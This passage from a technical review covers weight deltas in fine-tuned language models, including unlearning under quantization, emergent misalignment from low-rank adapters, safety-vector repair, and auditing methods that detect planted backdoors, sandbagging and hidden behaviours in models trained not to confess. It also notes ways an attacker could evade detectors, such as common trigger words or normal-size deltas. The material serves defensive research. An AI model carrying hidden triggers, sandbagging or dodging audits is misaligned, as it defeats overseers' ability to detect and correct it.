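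| ICLM 7B, rounding during training | — | 6.2 | — | 32.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 99.7 | 94.8 | 69.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary unlearning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.1 | 44.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | 0.0 | 0.1 | 62.2 | 50.3 |

With all three remedies, the novels stayed forgotten when the weights were rounded to 4 bits. SURE and rounding during training removed much of the model's knowledge of the wiki. When combined with gradient ascent and training on the wiki, SURE also lowered the score on a set of trivia questions from 6.7 to 0. Wang and colleagues did better than SURE on the news articles by training only the layers that matter most for forgetting. One of their models scored 38.9 on the articles it was meant to remember, compared with 32.5 for SURE and 48.2 for the original model after rounding.

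The LoRA results are better still, but in that study the ordinary unlearned models didn't recover the text either. Rounding never raised their score for reproducing it, with any of the four combinations of method and safeguard, on either the novels or the news. This conflicts with the paper's claim that ordinary unlearning deltas are often too small to survive rounding. Some of the models had hardly forgotten the news articles, so there was little to recover. Gradient ascent had made the model forget the novels completely, and rounding to 4 bits didn't bring them back. Whether rounding recovers the text therefore depends on the model and the training settings.

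Mishra and Mehreen penalise the model during unlearning if its scores for possible next tokens stay within 0.5 of the original's. They claim that this preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but their results on the news articles don't support it. At 4 bits, the unlearned model scored 24.4 for reproducing the articles without the penalty, and from 24.2 to 37.0 with it across ten settings. The original model scored 36.2 at 4 bits. Many small weight shifts can add up to a large change in the output without any single weight crossing a rounding boundary.

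Papers on newer unlearning methods often test the model after rounding its weights to 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding raised the score for reproducing the news articles only from 1.1 to 5.8, compared with 20.1 for a rounded model never trained on them. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of unlearned material at 4 or 8 bits, though 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced the model's other abilities. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) still finds that unlearned models generally retain more of the unlearned material at 4 bits than at 8.

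### Broad misalignment from low-rank deltas

Narrow training can also change behaviour far outside its subject. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues reported the same year. They fine-tuned aligned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material, so insecure code alone isn't enough.

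A low-rank delta is enough to misalign a model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used rank-32 adapters to build misaligned test models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, some of them emergently misaligned.

The effect of rank is hard to separate from the effect of scale. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) varies the rank of LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5, using a form of LoRA that divides its scale by the square root of the rank instead of by the rank. If the other settings stay the same, a rank-one delta gets nearly six times the scale of a rank-32 delta. Comparing deltas of equal size would show whether rank itself matters.

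A delta's low rank doesn't limit how strongly it acts or how many prompts it affects. Even at rank 1, each adapted matrix gets its own direction, and that direction can affect every token that passes through the layer.

Training such deltas can also take very little data or computing time. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* trained the smaller models to flatter users with about 20 examples, repeated ten times. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligning a model with a rank-32 adapter took 20 to 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

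A set of examples this small can't cover bad behaviour on every subject. The broad behaviour probably draws on patterns the model learned in pretraining, much as the 13-number update drew on existing mathematical skill. In both cases, a small delta had a large effect because it changed how the model used what it had already learned.

### Adding and subtracting safety deltas

Fine-tuning a safe model for some other purpose often weakens its refusals. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, repair this with task arithmetic. They add a "safety vector" to the weights of the weakened model. In general, such a vector is the difference between a safer and a less safe version of the same model:

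W_repaired = W_weakened + γ(W_safe − W_unsafe),

where γ sets the strength.

The repair lowered the rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with few trainable parameters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models. The fine-tuning tasks were instruction following in Chinese, English and Hindi, programming, and mathematics, and the models kept most of their performance on them. The safety delta and the task deltas were therefore largely compatible, even though the developers had trained them separately.

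Editing the weights may not be enough by itself. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) combines it with changes to the model's activations while it runs. On one set of harmful requests, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 42.4% of the time without any changes, 24.9% with a task vector alone and 11.8% with the full method.

A safety delta also contains whatever else differs between the safe and unsafe versions. If one version learned from long answers and the other from short ones, adding the delta will also change answer length. Matched training data reduces this problem. The medical datasets in the Qwen2.5 study, for example, have 7,049 matched examples of good and bad advice. Models trained on the two sets would learn much the same about medical topics and answer format, so subtracting one delta from the other would cancel much of what they share. Testing a repaired model only on harmful requests also can't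 show whether it has started refusing harmless ones.

### Refusal after delta compression

Researchers have found that safety training depends on a small part of a model's weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes safety behaviour as relying on low-dimensional, localised structures in a model's representations. Compressing the delta could therefore damage refusals while preserving most of its effect on other skills.

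There is little direct evidence on whether compressing the delta affects refusal. The main tests of DARE, BitDelta and D-QRELO covered subjects such as mathematics, programming and instruction following. *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images* (2025) measures the delta between Llama 3.1 8B and a safety model, Llama Guard 3, but Llama Guard classifies text as safe or unsafe, which is a different task from refusing a request in conversation.

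*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tests how often compressed chat models comply with harmful instructions, but it compresses whole models, which changes the base weights as well as the delta. For one form of pruning, it compares using harmful instructions as the sample text that guides compression with using text chosen to preserve general performance. The choice of sample text could also matter for delta compression. BitDelta tunes its scales on ordinary web text, which probably contains few requests that a model should refuse.

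In the IMPART comparison, DARE preserved 89% of WizardMath-13B's gain on school mathematics but only 9% of Llama 2 Chat's gain on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended conversation. Refusal may be similarly fragile, because a pretrained model can already solve some mathematics problems but has little tendency to refuse. A one-bit delta with untuned scales also weakens the fine-tune on average, which moves the model back towards a base that would comply. A direct test would compress a chat model's delta in steps, and at each step measure the model's mathematics score and how often it refuses harmful and harmless requests.

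## Reading what a fine-tune taught from its delta

Developers often release a model's weights without the data they trained it on. Anyone who has both the base and the fine-tuned weights can still compare them for signs of what the model learned in fine-tuning. This comparison is most useful for finding behaviour that ordinary questions rarely reveal, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

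Researchers test such methods mainly on planted models, which they or others have fine-tuned to have a known hidden behaviour.

### Monitoring the leading directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the SVD of each delta,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction, and its u is the matching output direction. In the small example matrix, the first piece changes both outputs equally, so its u points along (1, 1). The second raises one output and lowers the other by the same amount, so its u points along (1, −1).

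Their method, WeightWatch, has three steps:

1. For two matrices in each layer, one in attention and one in the feed-forward block, keep the 20 leading output directions of the delta.
2. Run the model on ordinary prompts. For each direction, record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the model's activations at any token.
3. Flag any new prompt that falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

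With t directions there are 2t records, and the latest of n ordinary prompts has a 1/n chance of breaking any given record. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% after 256,000 prompts. But widening the range may let a second prompt with the same trigger pass unnoticed.

These are the results for planted backdoors and for unlearned models, where the method should flag questions about the forgotten subject:

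| Model | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA backdoor, multiple triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, two types | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, multiple triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
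| Harry Potter unlearned | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
| Hazardous biology and hacking unlearned | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Harmful content unlearned | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 93 to 100% for backdoors, which leaves out the result in the second row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary prompts, and they got a much better result with other triggers. An attacker could deliberately choose common trigger words to get the same effect.

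They also tested BEAT, a detector that uses only the model's outputs, on the five models whose reinforcement learning had been poisoned. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of the triggered prompts, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%. BEAT had done better in its own paper, which measured false alarms on 100 short prompts. This test used a varied mix that included attempts to get around safety training.

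The directions affect behaviour as well as correlating with it. Zhong and Raghunathan restored 77% of one unlearned model's original score on hazardous biology by changing activations along these directions.

### Judging an adapter without running it

Some later work tries to detect backdoors in LoRA adapters from their weights alone. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of poisoned and harmless adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports the same for its own set of adapters, using simple measures of the delta's size. An attacker could probably evade detection based on size alone by training a backdoored adapter with a delta of normal size. The first paper leaves attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

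Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried to identify the training objective as well. He made 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained a classifier on their singular values and directions. It perfectly separated healthy adapters, which were trained with SFT, from those trained with DPO to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers. Because the training methods also differed, the classifier may have detected DPO rather than harm.

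The classifier also separated the harmful from the unhelpful DPO adapters, which is a fairer test. But the test set had only five adapters, and the adapters for each objective shared a random seed and differed mainly in training length, so the test adapters were probably very similar to the training ones. The classifier failed completely on adapters made without gradient training, rating all of them less suspicious than every DPO adapter.

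### Leading directions in released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also examined instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, none of which had anything planted in it for the test. They ran a million chat transcripts through each model and had GPT-5.1 describe what the ten highest- and ten lowest-scoring transcripts for each direction had in common.

For Qwen, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The directions correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user but didn't predict the difference between OLMo and Llama. The same test was not run on the base models, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the emoji use.

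OLMo's training data is public, so the directions can be checked against it more directly. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the sampled examples but accounted for three directions, while political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% and accounted for none. Leading directions can therefore suggest what to test, but they are not a complete list of what the training data contains.

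### Comparing activations on unrelated text

The second approach runs both models on the same text and compares their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tune. At each of the first five token positions, they average the difference in a middle layer:

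δ = average of (h_post − h_base),

where h is the activation vector. They then interpret δ in two ways. Patchscope inserts it into a simple prompt and records which tokens the model predicts. Steering adds an enlarged δ to the activations while the model answers unrelated questions. A model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking, for example, began to write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

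The researchers tested this on 33 planted models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, and six had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The last had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. An agent based on GPT-5 received the Patchscope and steering results and tried to identify the training objective, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5:

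| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Questions only, up to 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires little more than the general topic, so the 91% overstates how much the agent learned about each model. The comparison with questioning is still striking, but every model in this test had something to find, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

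*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual features in the activations instead of one average difference. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a shared set of features and uses them to rebuild both models' activations. Narrow fine-tuning changes the activations so little that ordinary crosscoders tend to miss its effects, so Delta-Crosscoder adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the models. In ten models with planted behaviours, it found features that strengthened or suppressed the trained behaviour when the researchers adjusted them. It performed about as well as the simpler averaging method. By default it also trains on the fine-tuning data, although Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it.

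### Training a model to describe its delta

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own training. They first fine-tune thousands of copies of one base model, each on a known subject. They then train a single adapter, A, to work with all of them. When the weights are

W_base + ΔW_i + ΔW_A,

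the model should answer "What topic were you trained on?" with the subject of fine-tune i. If A learns a general method instead of memorising the answers, it should also work on a new delta.

In the main experiment, each fine-tune made the model mention a hidden topic only after a secret three-digit code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 rank-one deltas and tested it on 100 others. A second experiment used 8,760 deltas for training, each from 100 invented news stories, and the adapter had to state the headline they shared. These are average scores out of 5 for Qwen3-4B:

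| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Asking 20 varied questions raised the score on hidden topics only to 1.38. The adapter did about as well as 20 questions that included the secret code, without seeing the code. It also worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger. But neither adapter was useful on the other's task, and a version trained to report the code itself failed on all 100 test models.

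*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much broader results with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and more varied training behaviours. The team also added a DPO stage that favours accurate descriptions over invented ones. In one test, nine models had learned to answer encoded harmful requests. The adapter had seen nothing similar in training, but its answers led to the right diagnosis in 57.8% of runs.

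False alarms are the main weakness. Two of the test models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tasks. The adapter reported sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but also in 15.8% of answers from similar models that didn't sandbag. When applied to the base model, it often reported behaviours from its own training set that the model didn't have.

### Are planted models too easy to read?

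Minder and colleagues note that their own results may partly reflect overfitting. If every training document is about cake baking, the model can reduce its loss through a constant bias towards that subject, which then also appears on unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the base model's. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models tested, while loss on ordinary text fell in two of them. This suggests that much of the trace comes from overfitting.

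Mixing other text into the training data weakened the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents reduced it substantially, and when the amounts were equal, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. A smaller Llama model also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, so there was less to find in that model. Mixing reduced learning less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

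Minder and colleagues also compared some planted chat models with the original pretrained models, so that the difference included all the chat training. The agent did about as well as before, so broad training doesn't hide a narrow subject that the model learned afterwards. But this result doesn't help find one unwanted behaviour that a model learned as part of broad training.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *AuditBench*, with 14 hidden behaviours planted across 56 models. They trained half of the models on synthetic documents and half on chats mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. They then trained all the models not to confess. An agent investigates each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour is right.

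The agent succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, which only questions the model. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for another such tool, in which a second model writes the openings of texts for the planted model to continue. The adapter's advantage may therefore be only about one point, far less than in the earlier tests on narrow models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result: an improved method that has a language model describe how two models differ did about as well as one based on internal features.

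The AuditBench results also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Tools that read the fine-tuned model's activations, without comparing them with the base model's, raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of document-trained models. When the training against confessing was stronger, the same tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models are still narrow fine-tunes and may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arose less directly.

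### Doing without the base weights

Computing the delta requires the base weights. Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights instead, and detection was perfect for some models and nearly random for others. Description adapters don't need the base weights at inference, but they work only on fine-tunes of the base model they were trained for.

Karvonen and Chua (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The trained model could recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had added, although it was not trained on activations from fine-tuned models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to models with different architectures. An auditor without the original base model could compare the fine-tuned model with an unrelated one, but many of the differences would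 not come from the fine-tune.

### Can a pruned delta still be read?

A delta's leading directions can be meaningful, as these methods assume, even though many deltas still work after losing 90% of their entries. A leading direction is a pattern across the whole matrix, and a random tenth of the entries can still show it.

A rough calculation, which does not come from these papers, shows how strong the pattern must be. Suppose an n × n delta has entries of typical size d. DARE adds a random error of about s = d√(p/(1−p)) to each entry. The largest singular value of such random errors is about 2s√n, and the delta's total squared size is n²d². A direction therefore stands out clearly if its share of the squared size is above

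4p / ((1−p)n).

For n = 4,096, this is 0.9% at a drop rate of 0.9 and 9.7% at 0.99. By a standard result on noisy matrices, a direction with 5% of the squared size would have a cosine similarity to the original of about 0.98 at a drop rate of 0.9 and about 0.72 at 0.99. Weaker directions would become indistinguishable from the noise at lower drop rates.

The readable directions in a delta may not be enough for the model to work. Truncating the delta often removed much of what the fine-tune had taught, even though the leading directions stayed intact. One direction can be enough to tell that the fine-tune was about cake baking without containing all the false facts it taught.

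The main experiments with all three approaches used complete deltas, while the pruning experiments tested only whether the models still worked. The planted models also had little in common with reasoning models trained by RLVR, whose deltas may be readable because much of each delta's size lies in a few directions. To test directly whether a pruned delta is still readable, one could prune a backdoored model's delta in steps and check after each step whether the trigger still works and whether WeightWatch still detects it.
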